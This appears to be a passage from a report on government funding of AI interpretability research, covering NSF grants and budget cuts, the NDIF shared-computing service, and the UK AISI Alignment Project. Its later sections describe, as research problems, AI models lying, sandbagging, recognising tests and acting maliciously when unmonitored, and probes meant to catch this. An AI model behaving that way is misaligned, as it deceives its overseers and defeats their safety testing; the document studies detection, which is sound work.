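Only Yao's grant is clearly for mechanistic interpretability. According to George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI's hood* (2026), Yao will study how models apply the syntax of a programming language, recall what code means, and reason while writing it. Yao will also study how training shapes these processes, and will use AI to automate some of the experiments. The team works mainly on open-weight models. The grant comes from CAREER, NSF's program for early-career professors, and averages about $135,000 a year. That might cover one or two doctoral students after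 the university takes its share for overhead.

Yao wants to know whether interpretability can "help us build better AI systems", a more practical goal than preventing the dangers that led Open Philanthropy into the field. NSF had given Yao an earlier grant for such work. *Moran and Yao to study interpretability for neural language models* (2023) reported that Yao and Kevin Moran were about to receive NSF money for a project on interpreting language models of source code.

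Ding's NSF project, *Toward Interpretable AI*, belongs to the older tradition of making models understandable by design. It uses "semantic prototypes", roughly typical examples of a concept that a model can compare with a new input. Peng's project is closer to explainability. *Beyond Predictions* (London, 2024) describes its goal as AI that can explain itself as a scientist would. Peng also leads the self-driving project above. If that project did belong to the safety program, Peng's safety funding went to the self-driving work, and the explainability work had ordinary funding.

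A search of grant titles would miss some of the interpretability research NSF supports. For example, the agency sponsored *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, a paper on testing descriptions of the features that sparse autoencoders find. (A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a model's activations into simpler pieces.) The award number begins with 20, which usually means that the researchers applied in fiscal year 2020. Sparse autoencoders became popular for studying language models only in 2023, so the original proposal was probably about something else. The freedom to change direction is an advantage of NSF grants in a fast-moving field, but it also makes NSF's contribution hard to measure.

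NSF also pays for infrastructure. For example, it gave Northeastern University a $9 million grant for a shared computing service that gives researchers access to the internals of large models.

### Budgets and terminations in 2025 and 2026

NSF says it invests more than $700 million a year in AI. This includes fundamental research, the use of AI across the sciences, and studies of AI's effects on society. Interpretability is a small part of this, though its share can't be calculated from the total. Even the whole safety program, at $10 million a year, would have been less than 1.5% of the total.

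In spring 2025, NSF terminated more than a thousand active grants, many of them on diversity or misinformation. *The Cost of the Trump Administration's Attacks on Research Funding* (Grawert, 2026) called the government's research cuts arbitrary and warned that they could set technology back by decades. Interpretability does not seem to have been a target, and both Yao's and Ding's grants date from the following year. A project that used interpretability to study bias against particular groups would have been at greater risk of termination.

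For fiscal year 2026, the White House proposed cutting NSF's budget by more than half. Congress refused and gave NSF's research account $7,176.5 million, the same as in 2024. *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* (Widder, 2026), a history of the agency, concluded that NSF's standing in the executive branch had collapsed but that the congressional appropriations committees still defended the agency.

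But money shifted between directorates within the account. NSF's six older research directorates lost $860 million, or 16%, between 2024 and 2026, according to Widder (2026), in *IMHO*. Over the same period, a newer directorate for technology and partnerships grew by 46%, to $901 million. Congress had instructed NSF not to let any directorate fall more than 5% below its 2024 level, but all six older ones fell further.

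The computing directorate, one of the six, ran the safety program and is the most natural source of interpretability grants. Widder singles out four cuts, ranging from 17% to 40%, in the social sciences, biology, geosciences and engineering. Computing is not among them, so its cut was probably between 5% and 17%.

NSF also withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had intended for research over the past year, about a fifth of its main research budget. The New York Times reported this in October, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). Some of this may be the same money that Widder tracked, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

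These cuts could affect grants that NSF has already awarded, because it pays "continuing grants" such as Ding's in installments. As of the published record, NSF had committed $418,410 of Ding's $597,729, and the remaining 30% depends on later budgets. A professor in this position has to decide whether to take on a doctoral student before knowing if the rest of the money will arrive.

Congress has not yet settled the 2027 budget. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that Congress has also not agreed on language to stop the administration from delaying or redirecting research money.

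AI has more political support than most subjects. In July 2026, the White House's senior science adviser said that federal research funding would fall overall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The $5 billion in the headline is for using AI in science, and a biologist can use a model to design proteins without knowing how it works. NSF still held its $8.5 million competition on the mathematics of AI, which closed in October, and it is taking part in AI Forge, the 2026 program with DARPA. Interpretability has probably suffered less than social science or biology, but it depends on a computing directorate that has less money than in 2024.

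### "Super intelligence"

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NSF has begun to comply. On its web page *Super Intelligence*, NSF now says it has invested in super intelligence research since the early 1960s.

This is a change of wording. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that the order defines the new term as whatever existing law already counts as artificial intelligence. NSF's notice mentions only its communications, and there is no sign that the order has changed what the agency funds. But the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies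 to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. A narrower definition could eventually affect which projects qualify for money, though that would require a further decision.

The new name makes NSF's spending easier to misread. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities, but the $700 million is not a budget for studying such systems. Agencies have also adopted the term inconsistently. The "Find funding in SI" link on NSF's page still searches for "artificial intelligence", so anyone looking for interpretability grants will need to search for both terms.

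## The National Deep Inference Fabric: shared computing for work on model internals

The National Deep Inference Fabric, or NDIF, is a free service that lets researchers read and change the internals of large open-weight models over the internet. "Inference" means running a trained model, and a "fabric" is a set of linked computers that many people can share. David Bau, who was lead author on both dissection papers, directs NDIF at Northeastern University in Boston, and NSF funds it.

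Most of the NSF grants described so far funded professors to study a particular question. NDIF's award pays for a facility, so it is a good test of whether governments can supply something interpretability researchers need and struggle to get elsewhere.

### Hidden internals and models that don't fit

The interface to a closed model hides its gradients as well as its activations. Gradients measure how much the output would change if an internal value changed slightly. Researchers use them to find which few of a huge number of internal values are worth testing with an intervention.

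Open-weight models remove this obstacle, but the largest of them don't fit on the machines that a university group usually has. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they need:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 billion bytes, or 810 gigabytes

That is only the space for the parameters. Running the model also takes memory for its activations, and computing gradients takes even more.

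Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which often come eight to a server. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, going by CoreWeave's *Specifications and availability for the H100 (InfiniBand) GPU instance*. A server with eight of them has 640 gigabytes, which is 170 too few for the 810-gigabyte model. The newer H200 has 141 gigabytes, according to Signal65's *Dell PowerEdge XE9680 H200 Cluster Infographic* (2025). A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, which leaves 318 for working memory after the model is loaded.

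Suppose ten university groups want to study this model. They could each load a copy or share one. The last row of the table assumes an H200 rents for $3 an hour and runs all year.

| | Ten separate copies | One shared copy |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for parameters | 8,100 gigabytes | 810 gigabytes |
| H100s needed | 160 | 16 |
| H200s needed | 80 | 8 |
| Yearly rent for the H200s | $2.1 million | $210,000 |

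Sharing the GPUs saves 90% because an interpretability experiment may occupy them for less than a second, after which the researcher spends an hour looking at the results. If all ten groups ran long experiments every day, they would have to wait for each other, and the saving would be smaller.

A group could instead compress the parameters to one byte each so that the model fits on a single server with eight H100s. But compression slightly changes the values the group wants to study, and many groups don't have eight H100s.

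University computing clusters don't solve the problem either. NDIF's *The Fabric* explains that clusters are set up for large, separate jobs and have no built-in way for users to share a loaded model. Each researcher waits for a machine, loads the model, runs the experiment and gives the machine back, and the next researcher loads the same model again.

### From a few lines of code to an altered model

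Researchers use NDIF through NNsight, a free software library that extends PyTorch, the most common toolkit for building neural networks. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, explain the design with an experiment on Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The prompt is "The truth is the", and the researcher wants to know what happens if three neurons in the middle of the network become strongly active. On NDIF, the experiment would go as follows:

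1. The researcher writes a few lines of code that set neurons 394, 5490 and 8929 in one layer to the value 5, and that ask for the model's output.
2. NNsight does not run these lines immediately. It turns them into an intervention graph, which records each operation and which other operations it depends on. The graph connects to the model through getters, which copy a value out of the model, and setters, which put a new value in. Here, a setter writes the 5s and a getter reads the output.
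3. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF. To request this, the researcher only has to add "remote=True" to the code.
4. NDIF passes the graph to a machine that already has the model in memory.
5. The model processes the prompt as usual until it reaches the chosen layer. The setter then replaces the three values, and the later layers compute with the replacements.
6. NDIF sends back the values that the researcher marked for saving and discards the rest.

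Llama completes the sentence with "lie" instead of "truth". This example mainly demonstrates the software. It shows that these three neurons can reverse one of Llama's answers, but Llama may not normally use them to form opposites, and they may not reverse its answers to other prompts.

Discarding most of the values matters because activations take up a lot of space. Gemma, the small model in the Dallas experiment, produces 34 lists of 2,560 numbers for each word. At two bytes per number, the activations for a 1,000-word prompt take up about 174 megabytes, and larger models produce much more. With NNsight, a researcher who needs one number from each prompt can calculate it on the server and download only that. Researchers can also combine many runs into one request, for example to train a small classifier on a model's activations without downloading them.

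The same code runs on a researcher's own computer, so a student can develop and debug an experiment on a small model, then switch to a large model on NDIF.

The graph also lets people who don't know each other share one copy of a model. In 2021, Anthropic described Garcon, an internal system that its researchers use to examine large models on remote machines. Garcon runs whatever code the researcher writes. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this makes it unsafe for two people to use the same copy of a model, so each user needs a separate one. Separate copies are practical for a company with many GPUs and a small team of trusted employees, but not for a free national service.

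### How fast it is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with a conventional cluster on activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one prompt into another. In one example, copying the activations for "Colosseum" into a sentence about the Louvre makes the model place the Louvre in Rome. The times below are in seconds.

| Model | Loading, cluster | Loading, NDIF | One run, cluster | One run, NDIF |
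|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.99 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43.62 | 0.70 | 1.99 | 2.37 |

NDIF saves loading time because the model is already in memory, but each run takes longer, presumably because the request has to travel to the server and back. With the 70B model, a researcher on NDIF starts about 43 seconds ahead and then falls behind by 0.38 seconds per run, so the cluster is ahead by the 114th run. With the 8B model, the cluster is ahead by the ninth run.

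They found the same pattern with OPT, an older family of models from Meta. Loading on the cluster took 0.6 seconds for the smallest version and 23.7 seconds for the largest, which has 66 billion parameters. On NDIF it always took less than half a second.

A researcher with a suitable cluster and a thousand prompts to test should therefore probably use the cluster. These times exclude both the wait for a free machine, which can be far longer than 43 seconds, and any wait on NDIF. In a separate test, up to 100 simulated users sent short requests to a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The typical response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users because the server handled requests one at a time. The team planned to let the server process several together.

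The other system they discuss is Petals, which splits a large model across volunteers' computers. This solves the memory problem without a supercomputer, but the researcher's own calculations still run on the researcher's machine, so activations have to be sent there and, after an intervention, sent back. For Gemma, one layer's activations for a 1,000-word prompt come to about 5 megabytes. Uploading them over a home connection at 20 megabits a second would take about two seconds, and an experiment that changed all 34 layers would spend more than a minute on uploads alone. NDIF avoids these transfers by making the changes on the machines that host the model.

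### Did researchers need bigger models?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues supported their case for NDIF with a survey of 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. They looked up how the largest model in each paper scored on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. In 60.6% of the papers published since February 2023, that model scored below 40%. Guessing would score 25%, so most of these recent papers studied models with little of the knowledge MMLU tests.

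The models researchers studied also fell further behind publicly released models in size. In 2019 and 2020, the median publicly released model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers. By 2024, it was 10.3 times as large.

The survey shows which models researchers used, but not why. Small models are easier to understand, and a researcher may choose GPT-2 to compare results with earlier papers that studied it. Some of the gap would remain even if everyone had free computing. The sample also came from the citations of a single review article, and the team had to estimate the MMLU scores of a few older models from their size.

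The survey is also out of date. Small models have improved so much that a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters scores well above 40% on MMLU. A repeat of the survey would probably find far fewer papers below 40%, even if researchers had not moved to larger models. *NDIF*, the team's 2026 conference abstract, still cites the same 184 papers as evidence of a 40% performance gap between the models that people study and the best ones. The gap in size is probably the better argument now, but it needs new data too.

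Hardware has changed as well. When NSF announced the award, it said that academia lacked access to the internals of the largest language models. A single H200 server can now hold Llama 3.1 405B, and new free services run large open models for academics. Most academics still lack a way to see inside a model of that size while it runs.

### What NSF agreed to pay

NSF announced the $9 million in May 2024. The award is a cooperative agreement that runs from May 1, 2024 to April 30, 2028, according to HigherGov's copy of the federal award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*.

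NSF commits the money in stages. It began with $1,609,400 and had committed $6,191,643, or 69% of the $9 million, by August 12, 2025, within the first third of the four-year agreement. NSF had about $2.8 million left to commit, so NDIF was less exposed to the 2026 budget cuts than a professor whose grant had just started.

The award also survived a change of president. NSF's program director for NDIF had justified it partly as fitting President Biden's executive order on safe AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But NSF also expected the project to train students and help fields from medicine to linguistics, and a facility with many kinds of user is easier to defend when priorities change.

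The $9 million is only part of the public cost. NDIF's computing comes from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois, which NSF funds separately. NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI* reported extra money for the center's two AI machines, though many other projects use them.

The NDIF award mainly pays for people and what they build. NDIF lists Bau and four other professors, three software engineers and an outreach manager. The agreement also calls for a training program with a consortium of 63 universities and colleges. The award averages $2.25 million a year, more than ten times the assumed rent on an H200 server.

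Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024) described the project as involving industry partners, but the award record lists no money from outside the federal government. NSF paid for the agreement itself, though companies may have helped in other ways.

### The service in 2026

NDIF was open for use by 2026, although NSF's progress report from that year, *NAIRR at 2 years*, still described it in the future tense. NDIF's equipment is modest for a national facility. *Cracking open AI's black box*, published by NDIF, lists one server with eight H200 GPUs and six servers with four A40s each. The A40 is an older GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, so four of them can hold a 70B model but have far too little memory for Llama 3.1 405B.

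The same page marks Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot", which seems to mean that they are in memory and ready to use. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, are only "warm", probably because they don't fit in memory together. Llama 3.1 405B needs 810 gigabytes and DeepSeek R1 needs 671, even at one byte per parameter. The total is 1,481 gigabytes, more than the H200 server's 1,128. NDIF can run either model but not both at once, so a researcher who wants one may have to wait while NDIF unloads the other.

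NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also features two smaller language models and FLUX.1-Schnell, which generates images. Researchers can ask NDIF to load other open models on demand, including checkpoints, the copies developers save during training. Checkpoints are useful for studying how a model acquires an ability. NDIF has narrowed the gap in size more than in age, since the two largest models date from 2024 and January 2025.

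Its usage is harder to judge. NDIF counts more than 1,200 members in its online discussion group and more than 100 universities and labs. Those figures measure interest, but not how many people run experiments in a typical week or how often the service fails. Both would matter to a student deciding whether to build a thesis on it.

NDIF says that it and NNsight have together supported more than 110 published papers, but its list of research that uses the service had 32. The larger number probably includes papers by researchers who ran NNsight on their own machines. Topics include whether a model represents a concept the same way across languages and how it tracks what a character in a story believes.

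The 32 papers are an upper limit on the research that would not have happened without NDIF. Llama 3.1 8B needs only 16 gigabytes for its parameters, so someone who used NDIF to study it could have used one good GPU instead. A paper on the 405B model is much more likely to have depended on NDIF. NSF could easily find out what its money made possible by sorting the papers by model size.

NDIF has also tried to reach people who don't write code. In October 2025, it opened a public test version of Workbench, a website for examining the internals of models with up to 405 billion parameters (NDIF, 2025). Workbench may help linguists or psychologists more than interpretability specialists, who already know how to program.

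### Closed models, foreign users and the end of the money

NDIF can't run closed models such as Claude or GPT. NNsight's design would let a company accept intervention graphs from outsiders, much as NDIF does with open models, without handing over its parameters. But the company would have to agree, and it might worry that competitors would use the activations to copy its model.

NDIF therefore depends on companies continuing to release large models. A separate NSF award to the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that builds open models, is a partial safeguard if they stop. NSF's *Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science* lists the award's estimated total as $75 million.

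Eligibility is another limit. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues offered early access to researchers with a US affiliation, after a short application. Having a US collaborator is now enough. NDIF may not apply this rule strictly, since its *Get Started* invites readers to register for a free key and describes all its models as open for public use. Anyone NDIF excludes can install NNsight and NDIF's server software for free, but must find their own GPUs.

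The agreement ends in April 2028, and no successor is certain. A doctoral student who starts in 2026 and takes five years will need the service for three years after that. The most likely home for NDIF is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), an NSF-led program that gives researchers access to computing and already supports NDIF. NSF announced in 2026 that it would turn NAIRR from a pilot into a lasting national resource. That might secure the GPUs, but not necessarily the salaries of the engineers who keep NNsight working as new models come out.

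### Why no company or foundation had built it

Cost is a poor explanation. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million to NSF's safety program, more than half of NDIF's four-year cost. Converge Digest reported that DeepInfra, which runs open models for paying customers, raised $107 million in May 2026.

Companies also had the skill, since Anthropic had a similar system, Garcon, three years before NDIF's award. But Anthropic built Garcon to study its own models, and opening it to outsiders would have exposed those models' internals.

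DeepInfra looks like a more natural builder. It owns GPUs and hosts more than 200 open models, whose parameters are public. Yet it offers them through the standard text interface that OpenAI made popular. Its business depends on volume, and it processes nearly five trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a week. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that the popular programs for serving models at high speed, such as vLLM, don't let users inspect or modify the model. A host would have to give up some of that speed, or write new software, for a group of customers that may number in the low thousands and includes many students.

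Lack of profit can't be the whole reason, because public computing centers have made the same choice. Jetstream, an NSF-funded cloud service for academics, had four open models in October 2026, according to its *Inference Service Overview*. It offers them through a chat page and an interface like OpenAI's. The Department of Energy's Argonne National Laboratory launched a larger service in May 2026. *ALCF launches first large-scale AI inference service for open science* (Collins, 2026) presents it as a tool for analyzing data and testing ideas. Most scientists want a model's answers and have no use for its activations. NDIF needed a lab that wanted the activations enough to write unusual software, and a funder willing to pay engineers to maintain it.

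A foundation could have been that funder. Open Philanthropy supported six of the twenty people who wrote the NNsight paper, including Bau. Manifund, a platform where donors let chosen experts give out grants, supported a seventh. So philanthropists were already paying for research in the same lab and may have paid for some of the ideas behind NDIF.

NSF had some advantages. It has an office for shared computing, which funded the award, and it had already paid for the machines in Illinois. It also has a duty to serve universities across the country, which helps explain the training program. A foundation focused mainly on AI safety would have had less reason to support interpretability training at 63 colleges.

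These advantages were useful but probably not decisive. A foundation could easily rent one H200 server and hire engineers as readily as NSF can, and it wouldn't have to ask whether users have an American collaborator. If NSF had turned Bau down, Open Philanthropy might well have paid for a smaller version. NSF's money probably mattered most for the size of the service, its four years of fairly secure funding, and its reach beyond the labs that philanthropists already knew.

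## The UK AI Security Institute's grants and the Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Unlike NSF, which only funds outside research, AISI also employs its own researchers. Its flagship grant program, the Alignment Project, announced 60 awards in February 2026 from a fund of £27 million. Governments, philanthropies and AI companies contributed to the fund.

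Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend and keeping them under human control as they become more capable. AISI invited proposals on interpretability, among other subjects, but most of the projects it has publicized are about something else.

### Research inside the institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says on its website for the fund, *The Alignment Project*, that it has recruited over 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also has priority access to leading models. Much of its published work tests what models can do, such as how well they persuade people or carry out cyberattacks.

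The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. By this measure, outside researchers with enough computing power can study the internals of models that are only about half a year behind the best closed ones.

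AISI's alignment team works on AI systems that might cause serious harm while acting on their own and outside human control. The AI Security Institute's *UK AISI’s Alignment Team* describes how the team sketches "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and looks for steps that nobody can yet support. The team then tries to turn each gap into a well-defined problem for specialists in an existing field. A government team can find more of these gaps than it can fill, so it makes sense for the institute to pay outsiders as well.

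The institute's own contributions to interpretability include a problem called "eliciting bad contexts", which Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and colleagues set out in 2025. A context is everything a model is given as input, such as instructions, documents and the conversation so far. A model might behave well in every test but act maliciously in a rare context, for example one that suggests nobody is monitoring it. Irving and colleagues wanted to know whether a model contains enough information for researchers to construct such a context rather than find one by chance. Developers could then train the model on situations closer to those in real use.

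### Who paid

AISI opened the Alignment Project on July 30, 2025, with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The funding had grown by another £12 million by February 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft joined. The table lists the backers AISI names.

| Kind of backer | Names |
|---|---|
| Public bodies | AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and the AI safety institutes of Canada and Australia |
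| Philanthropies and other nonprofits | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Renaissance Philanthropy, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research |
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Investors | The Safe AI Fund and Sympatico Ventures |

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research is hard to classify as a government or non-government funder because it joined the Alignment Project in partnership with the Canadian government's safety institute. Coefficient Giving, which co-funded NSF's safety program when it was called Open Philanthropy, is not on the project's list of backers.

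The public share of the £27 million is at most 79%, because OpenAI gave £5.6 million, or 21%. The exact share is unknown because the other backers' contributions are undisclosed. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, but it is unclear from the government's announcements whether the total includes them.

| Assumption | Known company money | Most that public bodies could have given | Public share, at most |
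|---|---|---|---|
| The total excludes Amazon's credits | £5.6 million | £21.4 million | 79% |
| The total includes all £5 million of them | £10.6 million | £16.4 million | 61% |

The true share must be lower, since Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Microsoft and others also contributed. The British government's share is lower still, because the public bodies include Canadian and Australian ones. Governments may well have paid for more than half of the fund, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

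By the standards of alignment research, this was a lot of money. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. At the exchange rate OpenAI used, £27 million is about $36 million, though some of the British grants run for two years. (Open Philanthropy is Transformer's main funder.)

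The fund was very small by the AI industry's standards. Quinn, in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, called it "a rounding error" beside spending on AI development, and questioned how seriously its backers took it. OpenAI's contribution was about a thousandth of one percent of the $850 billion valuation that Quinn reported it was close to reaching. That comparison is a reasonable way to judge OpenAI's generosity but a poor way to judge the fund's usefulness, since a university group that can hire three more researchers gains just as much however rich its sponsor is.

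### What a grant included

Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. If AISI and its partners spent the whole £27 million on 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

Grantees could also get computing through £5 million in Amazon credits, which all of the projects had to share. At an assumed $3 an hour for each H200 GPU, the credits would pay for about 32 eight-GPU servers for a year, but Amazon may value them at higher prices. NDIF has one such server. AISI also offers credits for using models through their developers' text interfaces, which don't reveal activations.

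AISI does not list access to the internals of closed models among the benefits for grantees, even though OpenAI and Anthropic both back the fund and it gave AISI an obvious chance to negotiate that access. Grantees seem to have been in much the same position as other academics, but with more money to run open models.

Each grantee had a "research sponsor" at AISI and typically had a call with them every month. In American terms, this makes the awards more like cooperative agreements than ordinary research grants. Companies could also apply, but might receive venture capital in exchange for a share of the business.

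The other terms are in the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Several of them would matter to an interpretability lab:

- AISI recommended that projects last between 6 and 24 months, or only 4 to 6 months if AISI funded them directly.
- The money could pay a doctoral student who worked on the project, but not for a full four-year doctorate.
- AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, after the grantee had reported on its milestones.
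- Grantees own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide license to use it and can pass that license on.
- Any limits on publication depended on the funder and the project.

Payment in arrears is a nuisance for a university and could be a serious problem for a new nonprofit, which has to pay salaries before the government reimburses it. The projects are short, which suits postdoctoral researchers better than students.

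### From 800 applications to 60 grants

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, less than 7.5% of the total. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

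The selection had five steps:

1. Applicants described the problem and their approach in up to 500 words, their timetable in another 500, and their budget in 200.
2. AISI's research sponsors judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. A proposal had to pass on all five counts.
3. Shortlisted applicants spent three or four weeks improving their proposals with a sponsor.
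4. A panel assessed the full proposals. AISI kept the sponsors off it so that they couldn't argue for projects they had helped to write.
5. A selection board made the final decisions.

AISI planned to review the proposals quickly. Applications closed on September 10, 2025, and shortlisted applicants were to hear a week later. With over 800 proposals, that meant assessing more than 110 a day. Final decisions were due by November 19, ten weeks after the deadline. That is much faster than NSF aims to be and about as fast as Coefficient Giving. AISI announced the winners in February 2026, though it may have told them earlier.

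A first round this fast probably favored ideas that are easy to explain in 500 words. It also let AISI consider people who would never have written a 15-page NSF proposal, including mathematicians and economists new to alignment.

### Could the backers choose the projects?

OpenAI says it had no influence on selection. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the money as paying for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. This is believable because OpenAI announced its contribution three months after the final decisions were due.

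The Alignment Project's rules allowed funders more influence than OpenAI says it had. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder could review and score the full applications by its own criteria, and the final decisions would take those reviews into account. The guidance doesn't identify the members of the selection board, so a contributor may have had a vote. Open Philanthropy had no such rights in its program with NSF.

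Some backers also seem to have kept control of the money they gave. AISI distinguishes projects it funds directly from the rest, and only certain backers would consider funding companies. The Alignment Project is therefore probably partly a pooled fund and partly a set of separate budgets that share one call for proposals. In that arrangement, a backer can influence where its own money goes without having any say over the rest.

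AI companies could also have influenced the fund earlier, when it decided which subjects to encourage. Two of its seven expert advisers have ties to such companies. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, sits on OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind. The other five include professors such as Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser, and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

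OpenAI argues that AI companies are best placed to do research that needs the most advanced models and a lot of computing, while independent researchers should explore theories and unusual ideas that no company has planned for. Under that division, interpretability research on the largest models would fall mostly to the companies. But OpenAI can't have caused the fund's preference for theory, because AISI published its research agenda months before OpenAI joined. No public evidence suggests that any company steered money toward or away from a project.

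### What AISI wanted from interpretability

Interpretability is one of at least eleven research areas in the Alignment Project's agenda, according to My Research Connect's *AISI Alignment Project*. Others include cognitive science, game theory, cryptography and computational complexity theory. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project by UK AISI* explains that the institute deliberately concentrated on areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates. Interpretability was already popular in that community, so it was unlikely to benefit most.

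*Interpretability*, part of the AI Security Institute's research agenda, sets out four problems, all concerning model internals: detecting lies, keeping methods useful on future models, changing a model's behavior through its internals, and finding contexts that make a model behave badly.

**Lie detection.** The simplest lie detector for a language model is a linear probe, a small formula that researchers train on a model's activations. They collect examples in which the model is honest and others in which it lies, and record the activations at one layer. If the layer has n activations, h₁ to hₙ, the probe computes

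score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b so that the score is positive for lies and negative for honest answers. Suppose a tiny model has three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the trained weights are 1, 0.5 and −2, with b equal to 0.5. The score is 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1, so the probe classifies the answer as a lie. For Gemma, n would be 2,560.

The probe may have learned to recognize something that merely accompanies lying. For example, AISI is concerned that researchers looking for what a model believes might instead find what the model thinks its user believes. The two are the same when the user is right, but they differ if the user thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe trained only on examples with well-informed users could then give the wrong answer.

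AISI also wants to know whether all lies by AI models depend on some common mechanism. If they do, a detector that works on today's models has a better chance of working on stronger ones. It also asks what happens when a developer penalizes a model every time the detector reports a lie. The model might stop lying, or it might learn to lie in ways the detector misses. AISI suggests combining probes with interrogation, because questions can target a specific claim while a probe might catch a model that lies convincingly.

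Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into simpler pieces, take a lot of computing power to train and have known faults. One is that a piece can have "holes". For example, a piece that seems to represent animals might stay inactive for dogs, perhaps because another piece already covers them, so someone using the animal piece to monitor a model would miss dogs.

A harder problem is that researchers usually work out what a piece means by looking at the words on which it is active. If future models do much of their reasoning in activations, without writing it out, there may be few words to look at. AISI also asks whether these methods can explain concepts that no human has, and suggests testing them on chess programs that play better than any person and on models trained on biological data.

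**Useful interventions.** AISI wants researchers to make tests of models more reliable by editing the models' internals. Models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, and might behave better as a result. They might also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. An intervention could suppress a model's awareness of the test or bring out the ability it was hiding. AISI concedes that no such method has yet proved reliable enough to be a central technique.

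**Bad contexts.** The agenda asks researchers to work on Irving's problem by studying the model's internals. For example, they might find the part of a model's activations that corresponds to a dangerous behavior, then search for text that activates it strongly.

All of this is much closer to mechanistic interpretability than DARPA's Explainable AI program was, and AISI assumes that the model might be trying to mislead the people who test it. Researchers could also propose work on one of AISI's problems without first defining safety for a whole system, which was a requirement of NSF's safety program. But AISI was funding tools for catching and controlling dangerous models. A researcher who only wanted to understand how a model does arithmetic would still have had to explain how the answer would reduce a risk.

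### What the money bought

None of the three projects that AISI chose to illustrate the fund's range is mainly interpretability research, if that means research whose central method is to examine or change a model's internals.

The nearest is Scientist AI, from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and they communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The system is meant to be understandable by design, though either component could reach its conclusions in a way that its messages don't reflect.

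In the second project, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules, incentives and control over a system's memory could shape its behavior. The third, by Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford, tests a training method whose results should be easier to predict. This project aims to steer training rather than to explain the finished model.

A project at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, Germany, comes closer to qualifying as interpretability research. ELLIS Institute (2026) announced that the British science department would pay five researchers to work full time for two years on test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping lead the project. They plan to release probes and steering software, both of which work on a model's internals, along with benchmarks and recipes for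 training models that show test awareness. The project is still borderline because the team lists access to internal mechanisms as one of six research areas.

An experiment of this kind can follow the logic of the Dallas experiment. The researcher gives a model the same request twice, worded once like a test and once like a message from a real user, and compares the activations. If a consistent direction separates the two, the researcher removes it and runs the test again. A model that behaves worse after the edit may have been behaving well only because it recognized the test. The edit may also have damaged something else, so the researcher has to check that the model's other abilities are intact.

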